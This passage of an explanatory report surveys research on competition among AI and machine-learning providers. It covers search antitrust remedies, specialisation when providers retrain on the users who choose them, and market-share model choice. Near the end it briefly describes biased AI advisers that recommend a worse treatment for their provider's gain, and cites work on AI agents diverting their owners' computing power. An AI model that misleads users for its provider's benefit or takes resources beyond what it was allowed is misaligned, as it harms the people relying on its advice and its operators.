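Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other partners, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026. Google has also complained to the trial court that the enforcers' proposals for the details of the remedies go beyond that court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

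In the European Union, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* records the final decision of July 16, 2026, which sets out how Google must share the data and allows firms whose AI chatbots offer search to apply for access. Search Engine Land notes that the decision carries no fine because it clarifies a duty rather than finding a violation. The Commission can amend the measures later in response to market developments, independent evaluations and privacy assessments.

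The argument over the European rules was largely about rare queries. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that Google failed to remove more than 90 percent of unique queries from the shared data. Rivals will get daily records and can have access for five years, at a price based on Google's costs. If the Cliqz results hold more widely, the disputed queries are the ones a small engine needs most. They are also the hardest to anonymize, since someone who searches for an unusual illness and a small town may be identifiable from the query alone.

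Chatbots may have more use for Google's click records than Bing does. Bing's main difficulty is that Google users don't try it, whereas many people already use chatbots for other things and would notice if the search results improved. Nobody has measured how much the records would improve a chatbot's answers.

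## Services that retrain on the users who choose them

In most of the models so far, data improves a product for everyone. But providers can also specialise, even without deliberately targeting anyone, as the music service with the extra jazz listeners did.

Specialisation can look good or bad depending on which of two losses researchers measure, because competition can push them in opposite directions. *Loss at the chosen provider* is the average error users get from the provider they use. *Full-population loss* is the average error one provider's model would make if everyone used it.

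### How two similar services drift apart

Suppose two music services, A and B, have 1,000 listeners between them. Half are cautious and want 2 new songs in every 10, and the other half are adventurous and want 8. Each service picks one number for all its listeners, because its model is too simple to tell the groups apart. A listener's loss is the square of the gap between the number they want and the number they get, so a service minimizes its listeners' total loss by picking the average of the numbers they want.

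By chance, A starts with 260 cautious listeners and 240 adventurous ones, and B starts with the reverse. A therefore plays 4.88 new songs in every 10, and B plays 5.12, so cautious listeners are slightly better off with A and adventurous ones with B. In each round, half of the listeners who would do better at the other service notice and move. Then both services retrain on the listeners they have.

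| Round | Cautious share of A's listeners | New songs in every 10 at A | Loss at the chosen provider | A's full-population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52% | 4.88 | 8.99 | 9.01 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.44 | 6.57 | 11.43 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.72 | 3.80 | 14.20 |
| 3 | 94% | 2.36 | 2.03 | 15.97 |
| 4 | 97% | 2.18 | 1.05 | 16.95 |
| Eventually | 100% | 2.00 | 0 | 18.00 |

B's figures mirror A's. A single service with all 1,000 listeners would play 5 new songs, and everyone would have a loss of 9. Competition eventually gives every listener exactly what they want, but each service becomes twice as bad for the population as a whole. If both services had started at exactly 5, no listener would have had a reason to switch, but a single switch would have started the same drift.

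### Why users gain on average

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) proves that users' total loss at their chosen providers never rises in markets like this one. A user who moves to a better provider lowers their own loss, and a provider that retrains lowers the average loss of its current users. The process works like *k-means clustering*, a standard method that sorts data points into k groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Here the users are the points and the providers are the centres.

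In nearly every stable outcome, each group of users is with a single provider, except in fragile cases where several providers all suit a group perfectly. This can be better than a market with one provider, where a minority that gets poor predictions may leave, so the provider learns even less about it. Dean and colleagues also show that if a provider doesn't fit all of its groups and splits into two, any difference between the halves, however small, moves the market towards a lower total loss.

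Dean and colleagues ran the model on 2018 Californian census data, with three providers predicting how long people's commutes take. The users were six racial groups, each making up between 1.2 and 61 percent of the population. Each group began almost evenly spread across the providers and ended up with a single provider. Total loss fell, but the market became racially segregated without anyone planning it. They accept that this would be undesirable wherever it matters that each provider's users represent the whole population.

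Like k-means, the process can get stuck on a poor division. In a case adapted from one of their examples, 45 percent of listeners want 2 new songs, 45 percent want 3, and 10 percent want 8. The average loss is lowest, at 0.225, when one service plays 2.5 for the two large groups and the other plays 8 for the small one. But the market can also settle with A playing 2 for the first group and B playing 3.91 for everyone else. Listeners who want 3 have a loss of 0.83 at B and would have a loss of 1 at A, so they stay. Listeners who want 8 have a loss of nearly 17 at B but would do even worse at A. The average loss is about nine times the minimum, yet no listener gains by moving and neither service gains by retraining.

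A single service would play 3.05 new songs, which is almost ideal for the listeners who want 3. Those listeners are worse off with two services under either arrangement. Dean and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 50 groups of users. As they added providers, up to one per group, total loss fell, but some groups' losses rose along the way.

### How many competitors are best

The drift in these examples assumes unlimited data. *Competing AI* reports experiments in which each provider learns only from the few users it attracts. In every round, a user arrives, every provider makes a prediction about that user, and the user picks one provider. Only the chosen provider learns the right answer. The parameter α measures how well users spot the better predictor. A user is e^α times as likely to pick a provider that is right as one that is wrong. At α = 0 users choose at random,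 at α = 2 they are about 7 times as likely to pick a correct provider, and at α = 8 about 3,000 times.

The researchers used three public datasets. Postures contains recordings of five hand positions, Adult Income contains personal details for predicting people's income bracket, and FashionMNIST contains pictures of ten types of clothing. Some competing providers used small neural networks, and others used a *nearest-neighbour* method, which copies the answer from the most similar example in its data.

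When four neural networks competed on Postures with a high α, three each became good at one hand position and the fourth at two, and all were poor at the rest. When eight networks competed on Adult Income, one came to specialise in men and another in women. Each provider started with only three random examples on these datasets, and chance differences between the providers' examples were enough to start this specialisation.

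The providers' accuracy on the whole population fell as users got better at choosing among them. Providers given the same number of users at random did better on the whole population. *Competing AI* also proves, for simple linear predictors and perfectly informed users, that in some cases k competing providers have on average at least 2k/(k + 1) times the full-population loss of a single provider. That is at least a third more loss with two providers and nearly double with many.

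The accuracy users got from their chosen provider often rose and then fell as the number of providers grew. On the Postures dataset with nearest-neighbour predictors, accuracy for users was highest with 16 providers. Simulated recommenders with repeat users showed a similar pattern.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that one provider with everyone's data is right 90 percent of the time, and that each of two providers with half the data is right 85 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. Both are then right for 72.25 percent of users, and exactly one is right for 25.5 percent. If users are three times as likely to pick a right provider as a wrong one, they get a correct prediction

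0.7225 + 0.255 × ¾ = 91.4 percent

of the time, which is slightly better than with one provider. Now suppose that there are hundreds of providers with hardly any data, each right 55 percent of the time. Users who choose equally well get a correct prediction only 79 percent of the time. They would have to be more than seven times as likely to pick a right provider before this crowd served them better than a single provider.

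The fall comes from dividing a fixed number of users among more providers. In the Postures experiment, 2,000 users shared among 16 providers left an average of 125 each. Su and Dean (2024), in *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, instead had 2,000 users arrive for every provider. They used Alabama census data to predict who had a job. As they added providers, each provider's accuracy kept rising on the users who chose it and falling on the whole population. The best number of providers therefore depends on how much data is available, and the figure of 16 is a poor guide to search engines or chatbots, which have far more users and other sources of data.

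### When providers become alike

Users in these markets benefit when providers make different mistakes, so anything that makes providers more alike can hurt users. *Competition over data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022) extended the earlier experiments by letting 18 providers buy data. A provider that was unsure about a user could offer a discount, which the user would accept in exchange for their data.

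Buying data made the average provider more accurate on all seven datasets. On the Postures dataset, average accuracy rose from 40.5 to 46.4 percent when each provider could buy 400 examples. But the accuracy of the provider that users chose mostly fell. On a dataset of insurance customers, it dropped from 87.5 to 81.4 percent. On the Adult Income dataset, the providers' predictions varied half as much, by one measure.

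Kwon and colleagues explain this with a formula. If a fraction Z of providers are right about a particular user, that user picks a right one with probability

Ze^α ÷ (Ze^α + 1 − Z).

When α = 2 and half of the providers predict correctly for each user, users get a correct prediction 88 percent of the time. If the providers then become identical and are all right about the same 60 percent of users, the average provider's accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent. But users now get a correct prediction only 60 percent of the time, because their skill at choosing no longer helps them.

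These accuracy figures leave out the value of the discounts. In Hagiu and Wright's model of entry, low prices in exchange for data were one of the main ways users gained, and a driver might reasonably prefer cheaper insurance to a slightly better plan. The loss of variety also matters less when users choose badly. If they choose at random, they get the average provider, and they benefit when providers buy data.

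Sharing data has a similar effect. Su and Dean compared three providers that learned only from their own users with three that all learned from everyone. When most users chose well, their loss was lower with separate data, because each provider could specialise. When many chose at random, shared data were better, because each provider learned faster and there was less to gain from specialising. Mandatory data sharing can therefore harm users by reducing specialisation. The models of search engines leave out this drawback because they rank providers on a single scale of quality.

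### Loyal users and overspecialisation

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies users who don't always compare providers. A share τ of choices follow a fixed preference, such as habit or brand loyalty, and the rest go to the provider with the lowest loss. The chosen provider then adjusts its model slightly to fit that user.

When τ is at least one half, a provider can end up with an arbitrarily high full-population loss even though a good general model exists. The proof uses two groups that need opposite predictions. In the music example, suppose 1 percent of listeners are cautious and loyal to A, while 99 percent are adventurous and loyal to B. A settles at 2 new songs and B at 8. A's full-population loss is then 35.6, but it would be 0.36 if A played 7.94 new songs. Making the cautious group smaller and its tastes more unusual can make this gap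 arbitrarily large.

Narang and colleagues call this the *overspecialisation trap*. A provider that can't serve some people well never sees them, so it can't learn to serve them better. The condition on τ ensures that the market can settle at only one point. Below one half, it may settle at different points depending on where the providers start, but the experiments showed similar gaps when only 30 percent of choices followed fixed preferences.

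This is compatible with the favourable result of Dean and colleagues because the two results are about different measures. Every listener in the example above has a loss of zero at their chosen provider. The general model has a low average loss, but it would give the cautious listeners a loss of 35, which barely affects the average because there are so few of them. A high full-population loss is therefore a problem for a provider that wants to grow and for anyone who ends up with the wrong provider, but it doesn't by itself mean that current users are badly served.

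### Learning from rivals' answers

The remedy that Narang and colleagues propose is for a provider to query its rivals' models about users it doesn't have, and to train on their answers alongside its own data. This is a form of distillation. The provider needs descriptions of those users but not the right answers. A streaming service, for example, knows which films exist and roughly who watches films, though not how another service's subscribers would rate them. Querying works in four situations:

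- Most rivals have good general models, so the provider can ask them all and take the median answer.
- One rival has a good general model, and the provider knows which one.
- The provider knows a group of rivals most of which have good general models, and takes that group's median answer.
- The provider knows which rival each kind of user prefers, and asks that rival about those users.

The last of these works even if every rival is a narrow specialist, as long as each one fits its own users. With enough queries, the provider's full-population loss is at most a constant multiple of

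(1 + 1/p)ε + B,

where ε is the loss of the best general model, B is the error in the rivals' answers, and p is the weight that the provider gives those answers. Querying therefore puts a ceiling on the loss, but the ceiling is low only if the rivals' answers are accurate.

The experiments simulated markets using real data. Five providers predicted either film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, or employment from Alabama census records. Each group of similar people was loyal to one provider, and 70 percent of choices followed that loyalty. The table shows one provider's results on the whole population before and after it gave substantial weight to its rivals' answers.

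| Source of answers | Accuracy on census data | Squared error on MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| The rival each user prefers | 60% → 78% | 6.2 → 3.5 |
| A known market leader | 55% → 75% | 5.1 → 3.1 |
| The median of all rivals | 52% → 77% | 4.7 → 3.1 |

A model that learned from everyone's data scored about 79 percent on the census data and had an error of about 2.95 on MovieLens, so querying closed most of the gap. Just 50 queries were enough to reach about 78 percent on the census data. Querying also helped on Amazon reviews, where nine providers judged whether a review was positive and each had loyal users in one product category. The gains persisted when the provider sent some of its queries to a random rival by mistake.

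These results measure how well a provider serves the whole population, which isn't always what its own users need. If A, which serves the cautious 1 percent of listeners, asks B about B's listeners and sets p to 1, it moves from 2 new songs to 7.88. Its full-population loss falls from 35.6 to 0.36, but its own listeners' loss rises from 0 to almost 35, and B is no better for them. Narang and colleagues recognise that a provider that cares mostly about its existing users may prefer a small p.

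A more flexible model could avoid this by telling the two kinds of listener apart and serving both, so querying is more promising for large language models than for the simple linear models in the theorem. But if every provider trained on every other provider's answers, they might all make the same mistakes, as in the experiments with bought data. In one run, two of the five providers queried and both improved, but the rivals' answers were fixed at the start. It is an open question whether the process would stay stable if all the models kept changing.

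### Users who lose out

Specialisation most obviously hurts newcomers, because they don't yet know which provider suits them. Once the two music services in the first example have fully specialised, a listener who picks one at random has an average loss of 18, compared with 9 under a single service. In one of the census experiments by Narang and colleagues, the worst provider was right about only 47 percent of the whole population, which is worse than tossing a coin. Newcomers can switch after a bad start, but only if they can tell that the provider is at fault.

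People who keep choosing badly lose out for longer. If a fifth of listeners always chose at random, A would settle at 2.6 new songs and B at 7.4. Listeners who chose well would have a loss of 0.36, and those who chose at random would have an average loss of 14.8. The overall average would still be much lower than under a single service, so a market's average can look good even when the people who choose badly have large losses.

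Loyalty can be just as harmful. Suppose again that the two groups are equal in size, with cautious listeners favouring A and adventurous ones favouring B, but that only 30 percent of each group choose out of loyalty. The market can then settle with each service mostly serving the group that favours the other. A plays 6.2 new songs because most of its listeners are adventurous people who compared the services. A's loyal cautious listeners have a loss of 17.6, and they are too small a share of its audience to bring its choice back close to their taste.

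For other people, choosing carefully makes no difference, because no provider has learned to serve them. The adventurous tenth in the three-group example were in this position. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for such cases in commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others between 2020 and 2022. On one set of recordings of spoken digits, three competing systems had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent. All three failed on 13 percent of the recordings, compared with the fewer than 3 percent expected if their mistakes had been independent.

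Improvements rarely reached these cases. When a system improved, only about 10 percent of the mistakes it corrected were on examples that both rivals had also got wrong, although such examples made up 27 percent of the mistakes it could have corrected. In one year, Amazon's system for judging the tone of a text corrected 303 mistakes on one dataset, and each was on an example that at least one rival had already got right. The study tested whole systems from outside, so it can't show whether they failed on the same examples because of competition or something else, such as similar training data. The systems are also several generations old. Still, their shared failures are a reason not to assume that rival products will specialise enough to cover everyone.

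## Firms that pick models to win market share

The music services in the previous section specialised without anyone planning it, because each retrained on data from the users who chose it. A firm can also specialise on purpose. If it knows which users its rivals serve badly, it can pick a model that wins those users, even if that model is worse on average.

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, work out what such a firm should aim for. In their model, every user needs one correct prediction and picks at random among the providers that get it right. A user whom every provider gets wrong doesn't use any of them. With two providers, the first one's market share is

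(a + d) ÷ 2,

where a is the fraction of all users its model is right about, and d is the fraction it is right about while its rival is wrong. Users in d count twice because the provider wins all of them, but only half of the users whom both providers get right.

Suppose both providers use the same model, which is right about 80 percent of users, so each has 40 percent of the market. The second provider then finds a model that is right about only 70 percent, but that includes 15 percent whom the first provider gets wrong. If it switches, it gets all of those 15 percent and half of the other 55 percent, which raises its share to 42.5 percent. The first provider gains even more, reaching 52.5 percent, because it now has 25 percent of users to itself. The share of users who can get a correct prediction rises from 80 to 95 percent.

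A firm can train a model to win market share by weighting each user in its data: 1 if no rival is right about that user, ½ if one rival is, ⅓ if two are, and so on. The firm needs to know how many rivals are right about each user, but not how their models work. When two different models compete, the more accurate one still wins more users, but this may not hold with three providers.

### Better predictions, worse results

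*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar model, except that if every provider would give a user the wrong answer, the user picks a provider at random instead of leaving. The main example has three providers and two possible answers, one right for 60 percent of users and the other for 40 percent.

Suppose three film apps compete for 1,000 users, of whom 600 want a comedy tonight and 400 want a thriller. The apps have no data on individuals, so each recommends the same thing to everyone. A single app would recommend a comedy and be wrong for 400 people, a loss of 0.4. If all three apps recommended comedies, each would have about 333 users. An app that switched to thrillers would have 400, so one of them switches. The other two then have 300 each, and neither would gain by following, since two thriller apps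 would have only 200 each. The thriller app is now the most popular, although it is the least accurate across all 1,000 users. Everyone can choose an app that recommends the right film, so the loss at the chosen provider is zero.

Now suppose the apps can tell who is watching alone. Of the 500 people watching alone, 300 want a thriller and 200 a comedy. Of the 500 with company, 400 want a comedy and 100 a thriller. A single app could now be right about 700 people, which lowers its minimum possible error, called the *Bayes risk*, from 0.4 to 0.3. With three apps, people watching alone still have both options, because an app gets more users by attracting the 200 comedy fans than by sharing all 500 people equally with the other two. But the 100 thriller fans with company are fewer than a third of their group, so all three apps recommend comedies to that group. Those 100 people get the wrong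 film, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

The general formula follows from the same comparison. Take a group of users who look alike to the providers, and let α be the fraction who need the less common answer. If all m providers give the common answer, each wins 1/m of the group. A provider that gives the other answer wins α. Somebody therefore breaks away if α is above 1/m, and then every user in the group can find a correct answer. If α is below 1/m, nobody breaks away and the error persists. The total loss is the average across all users of

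α if α < 1/m, and 0 if α > 1/m.

For the film apps, it comes to this:

| Number of apps | Loss without viewing data | Loss with viewing data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

With exactly five apps, the 100 thriller fans equal a fifth of 500 people, so either outcome is possible. Better data do harm only when they push a group from just above the threshold to below it. Below the threshold, the loss is α itself, so further improvement would help again. Three apps with the viewing data still serve users much better than one app would.

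The threshold changes if one provider is better known. Suppose there are two apps, and when both are right, 80 percent of users pick the famous one. The other app wins only 20 percent by copying it, so it has less to lose by being different. In this case, the apps randomise between the two answers, and the expected loss when α is above the lesser-known app's share w is

(α − w)(1 − w − α) ÷ (1 − 2w)².

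If thriller fans make up 25 percent of a group, the loss is about 0.08, compared with 0.25 if the two apps were equally famous. If better data reduced that share to 19 percent, both apps would always recommend comedies, and the loss would rise from 0.08 to 0.19.

Jagadeesan and colleagues tested whether the reversal occurs with real data by using CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs, and treating each photograph as a user. Five older image-recognition networks turned the photographs into numbers. Three to eight providers then each fitted a simple model that used those numbers to sort the photographs into two categories, and kept adjusting it to win more users.

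With three providers, users did better when the providers built on a network called VGG16 than on AlexNet, even though a single provider would have made substantially more errors with VGG16. With five or eight providers, users did better with AlexNet than with ResNet50, although ResNet50 was the better network for a single provider. With three or four, they did better with ResNet50. So the reversal also occurs outside made-up examples, but it depends on the number of competitors. The experiment also tested the models on the same pictures they had learned from, and it assumed that all providers built on the same network. That assumption roughly fits firms that adapt a shared base model, but not firms that build their own.

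### What two providers can guarantee

Einav and Rosenfeld prove that if two providers start with the same model and compete until they reach an equilibrium, at least as many users can get a correct prediction as before. So the findings above don't mean that competition makes users worse off than they would be without it.

To prove this, suppose two providers start with the same model, which is right about 80 percent of users, so each serves 40 percent. Either one can always go back to that model and win at least half of the 80 percent, whatever its rival does. At an equilibrium, each therefore has at least 40 percent, and together they serve at least 80 percent. The same argument works with more providers, because a firm that went back would still get at least an equal share. The guarantee covers only the total, so some people may lose a correct prediction they used to have.

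A similar argument limits how dominant either provider can become. If one had more than twice as many users as the other, the smaller provider could copy the larger one's model and win half of the users that model is right about, which would be more than it has now. Neither can therefore hold more than two thirds of the users the two serve. Both proofs assume that each provider can use any model the other can, which is doubtful if one has data that the other can't get.

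In Einav and Rosenfeld's experiments, providers started with the most accurate model they could train and then took turns adjusting it. The experiments used American records for predicting whether someone who had been arrested would be arrested again, and the Adult Income dataset from the previous section. The markets settled within two rounds. With simple linear models, two providers increased the number of users with a correct prediction by 28 percent on the general rearrest data, and six increased it by 50 percent. On the income data, the gains were 17 and 23 percent. The improvement was smaller with more flexible models, because the starting model was already right about more people. With three providers, the two flexible types tested raised the figure for income by only about 3 and 5 percent.

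Some providers gave up a lot of accuracy to win users. In one market with three providers, the first to move won the largest share, 36 percent, with a model that was right less than half the time. It alone served 28.5 percent of users, while its two rivals served mostly the same users as each other. When there were only two providers, moving second was usually better.

The experiments also reproduced the reversal that Jagadeesan and colleagues had found. On the rearrest data, more information about each person improved the two providers' predictions before they competed. After they competed, every user could find a correct prediction if the providers knew only two facts about each person, but only 84 percent could if the providers knew everything in the dataset.

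### Finding the provider that is right

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the question has a yes-or-no answer. If one provider predicted yes for everybody and the other predicted no for everybody, each user would have a provider that was right, although neither provider would know anything. The same caution applies to the film apps' perfect score before they had any viewing data. In both models, much of the accuracy comes from users picking out the correct answer.

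This is reasonable for films, because people can look at three suggestions and choose the one they like. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that users can try several providers and see which suits them best. Einav and Rosenfeld point to reputation and to finding out afterwards who was right. Neither helps much with a question you ask once, such as whether a mole is dangerous, because if three chatbots disagree, you don't know which one is right.

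Someone who picks one of the three film apps at random gets the wrong film 47 percent of the time before the apps have viewing data, compared with 40 percent under a single app. With the data, the error rate is 33 percent with three apps and 30 percent with one. For this person, better data help and competition hurts, which reverses both earlier conclusions.

The experiments on photographs barely address this problem. Users in those experiments were about 22,000 times as likely to choose a provider that was confident and right as one that was confident and wrong. In simulations with artificial data, the ratio was about 28, and better data could still increase the loss. Many real choices are probably much less reliable than that.

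A client who could tell which language model to trust on each legal question would get better answers than one who always used the best model or followed the majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, on average.

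### Choosing among generative models

Many firms that offer AI products don't build the underlying model. The design service Canva, for example, uses image generators from other developers. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies providers that each pick one model from a common pool. Users fall into groups with different tastes, and each group goes to the provider whose model it scores highest, splitting evenly if there is a tie. A provider's payoff is the fraction of users it wins multiplied by the score they give its model, as if happier users spent more.

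Their main example has two providers, two groups of equal size and these scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Model 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

At first, only models 1 and 2 exist. One provider uses model 1 and wins group A, for a payoff of 0.45. The other uses model 2 and wins group B, for 0.40. Neither would gain by copying the other, and users get an average score of 0.85.

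When model 3 becomes available, the provider serving group A adopts it because it can now earn 0.455. The other provider adopts it too, because it earns 0.42 by serving half of both groups at an average score of 0.84, and would earn only 0.40 by keeping group B to itself with model 2. Group A's score rises from 0.90 to 0.91, group B's falls from 0.80 to 0.77, and the average falls to 0.84. If one provider had kept model 2, the average would have been 0.855.

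The loss is small, and it depends on how the providers are paid. The second provider has half of the users whether it switches or not, so if it cared only about market share, it would have no reason to give up model 2. It switches because group A's users are more satisfied and therefore worth more to it.

Wei and colleagues describe the losers as a minority, although the two groups are the same size. Convergence can do much more damage when one group really is a minority. Suppose group A has 60 percent of users and only models 1 and 2 exist. A provider that used model 2 to serve only group B would earn 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32. If both providers use model 1, each earns half of 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.35, which is 0.34. Both therefore choose model 1, and group B gets a score of 0.35, even though model 2 would give it 0.80. If model 3 then becomes available, both providers adopt it, and group B's score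 more than doubles to 0.77.

So a large group can decide what everyone gets. With two groups and N providers, all of them stay with the majority's favourite model if

(pS + (1 − p)s) ÷ N ≥ (1 − p)t,

where p is the majority's share of users, S and s are the scores that the majority and the minority give the favourite, and t is the minority's highest score for any other model. The left side is an equal share of the whole market, and the right side is what a provider would earn from the minority alone. With models 1 and 2 and two providers, this happens once group A has about 58 percent of users.

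Wei and colleagues give a different condition, which is meant to cover any number of groups:

p ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2Γ/ρ).

Here ρ is the favourite's smallest lead over any other model among the majority, and Γ is the largest gap, in either direction, between the favourite and another model among everyone else. The idea is that a majority with a strong preference can impose it on others who are nearly indifferent. But the formula is unreliable, because the proof understates what a provider gains from having a group to itself. For models 1 and 2, the formula requires a majority of 95 percent, far more than necessary. In other cases the majority it requires is too small. Suppose there are three providers, a 60 percent majority scores two models at 0.90 and 0.80, and the minority scores them at 0.80 and 0.81. The formula requires a majority of only 17 percent. But if all three providers offered the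 favourite, each would earn 0.287 from a third of the market, while one that switched to the other model would earn 0.324 from the minority alone.

In an experiment with image generators, Wei and colleagues adapted one model into five versions that favoured different subjects, such as aircraft and cars or cats and dogs. They simulated six groups of users with different favourite subjects. When three providers chose from a pool of versions, adding versions for new subjects spread users more evenly across the providers. Adding a second version for cats and dogs, similar to one already in the pool, made the providers more alike. With all five versions available, adding providers raised the average score, but never to the best possible level.

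### When the customers also compete

Some users of AI compete with one another, so they don't want the same output as everyone else. If two illustrators ask the same image generator for a book cover, they may get covers too similar for either to sell well. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies this rivalry between users of AI tools, rather than rivalry between the firms that provide them.

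Suppose two illustrators use the same tool and there is demand for two designs, worth $3,000 and $2,000. If both make the same design, they split its value. An illustrator without a rival would always choose the first design, but when the two compete, each chooses it 80 percent of the time, because at that rate both designs earn the same on average. Buyers can then expect to get $3,600 of value, compared with $3,000 if both illustrators always made the first design. If each illustrator chose the first design only 60 percent of the time, buyers could expect $3,800, the most possible without coordination. The illustrators choose it more often than that because some of what they earn from it comes from taking each other's sales, which adds no value for buyers.

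Raghavan proves that these patterns hold generally in the model. Adding competitors or increasing the penalty for being alike makes people's output more varied, but never more varied than is best for society. Competition always produces at least half of the best possible total value. The proofs assume that users can change how varied a tool's answers are, but not which answers are most likely.

The model that does best on an ordinary test can lose its lead in such a market. Raghavan had six small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score less if someone else gives the same answer. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68 percent. But when many players could choose between the two, most chose Phi-3.5. Llama 3.1's first answer was usually good, but it had few other good ones, whereas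 Phi-3.5 could give many different valid answers. In a second experiment, players used four image generators to match real app icons. They didn't all choose the generator that was best on average, because each of the others sometimes came closest to what the customer wanted.

Raghavan concludes that competition among users will push developers towards more varied models. That is plausible for advertising, fiction and design, but much less so for tax advice or medical questions, where a correct answer is just as useful when other people get it too.

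### Which groups get a provider of their own

In the models of competing providers, a neglected group gets its own provider if serving that group alone is worth more to a provider than an equal share of all users. If all users are worth the same and always choose a provider, the group's share of users must be larger than one divided by the number of providers. Better technology can remove the incentive to serve the group separately in two ways. In the film example, better data left a group of dissatisfied users too small to be worth pursuing. In the example from Wei and colleagues, a better all-round model made an equal share of all users more valuable.

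It also matters whether dissatisfied users can leave. The film apps' users are captive, because people whom every app gets wrong still pick one. If they used no app instead, giving everyone the common answer would be worth less. With m providers, a group would then need to make up only more than 1/(m + 1) of users to get its own answer. Two apps without viewing data would recommend different genres and serve all 1,000 people, whereas with captive users both would recommend comedies and fail 400. People who can do without a service therefore have more influence over it than people who need it, which is bad for those who depend on a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer or a doctor.

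There is some evidence that language models make more similar mistakes as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public tests. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option substantially more often than the one-third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, also shared more errors, so the cause may be shared methods rather than competition for users. Either way, as the leading models improve, a person whom one of them fails can expect less from switching to another.

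## AI advisers with interests of their own

In most of the models so far, providers want users to choose them and don't mind what users do next. Advisers often do mind. A drug company that offered doctors an AI model for choosing treatments would care which drugs they prescribed, so its model might know the best treatment and recommend another. The strongest formal case that competition can solve this problem comes from Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They prove that users can get advice nearly as good as a perfectly loyal model would give, even if every provider is biased, as long as the biases offset one another. (The mechanism differs from the one that Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies, in which wages and prices discourage AI agents from diverting their owners' computing power.)

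### Hearing both sides

The argument builds on the theory of *Bayesian persuasion*, in which an informed sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule draws the right conclusions and then acts.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge in a court where two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor wants convictions and a defence lawyer wants acquittals. Both know the truth, but each plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict everyone. The defence lawyer says that all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones are innocent. Defendants the lawyer calls innocent are then equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and the judge acquits when in doubt. The judge reaches the right verdict in two thirds of cases, which is no better than convicting everyone.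 Consulting advisers with opposite biases therefore isn't enough unless they also respond to each other.

Research on whether competing advisers tell the truth has mixed results. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition can increase or decrease what senders (the advisers in these models) reveal, depending on what information each can send. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that senders with directly opposed interests reveal everything in most cases. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), senders who compete for a receiver's custom reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) obtains full disclosure with only two senders, but according to Collina and colleagues, the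 result relies on some chance that a rival wants exactly what the receiver wants. In a laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, in a paper also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did.

### The market alignment condition

In the model by Collina and colleagues, several providers have the same information, which the user lacks. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI model responds to anything the user says. The user learns these rules, talks to one or more of the AI models and chooses an action.

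Let u(a, y) be what action a is worth to the user when y is the true state of the world, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be what it is worth to provider i. The *market alignment condition* holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. A small ε means that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. No single provider has to be close, and nobody has to know the weights.

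Suppose companies A and B each make one drug and offer doctors an AI model. The right drug is worth 8 points to a patient and the wrong one 6. Each company values the patient's health as much as the doctor does, but also gains 6 points whenever a doctor prescribes its drug.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Worth to patient | Worth to A | Worth to B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
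| Drug A | Drug A | 8 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Drug A | Drug B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Drug B | Drug A | 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Drug B | Drug B | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |

Company A always prefers drug A, and company B always prefers drug B. But every prescription earns one of them the 6 points, so the average of their interests is always 3 points more than the patient's. With weights of ½ and c = −3, the condition holds with ε = 0.

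### Why bad advice doesn't last

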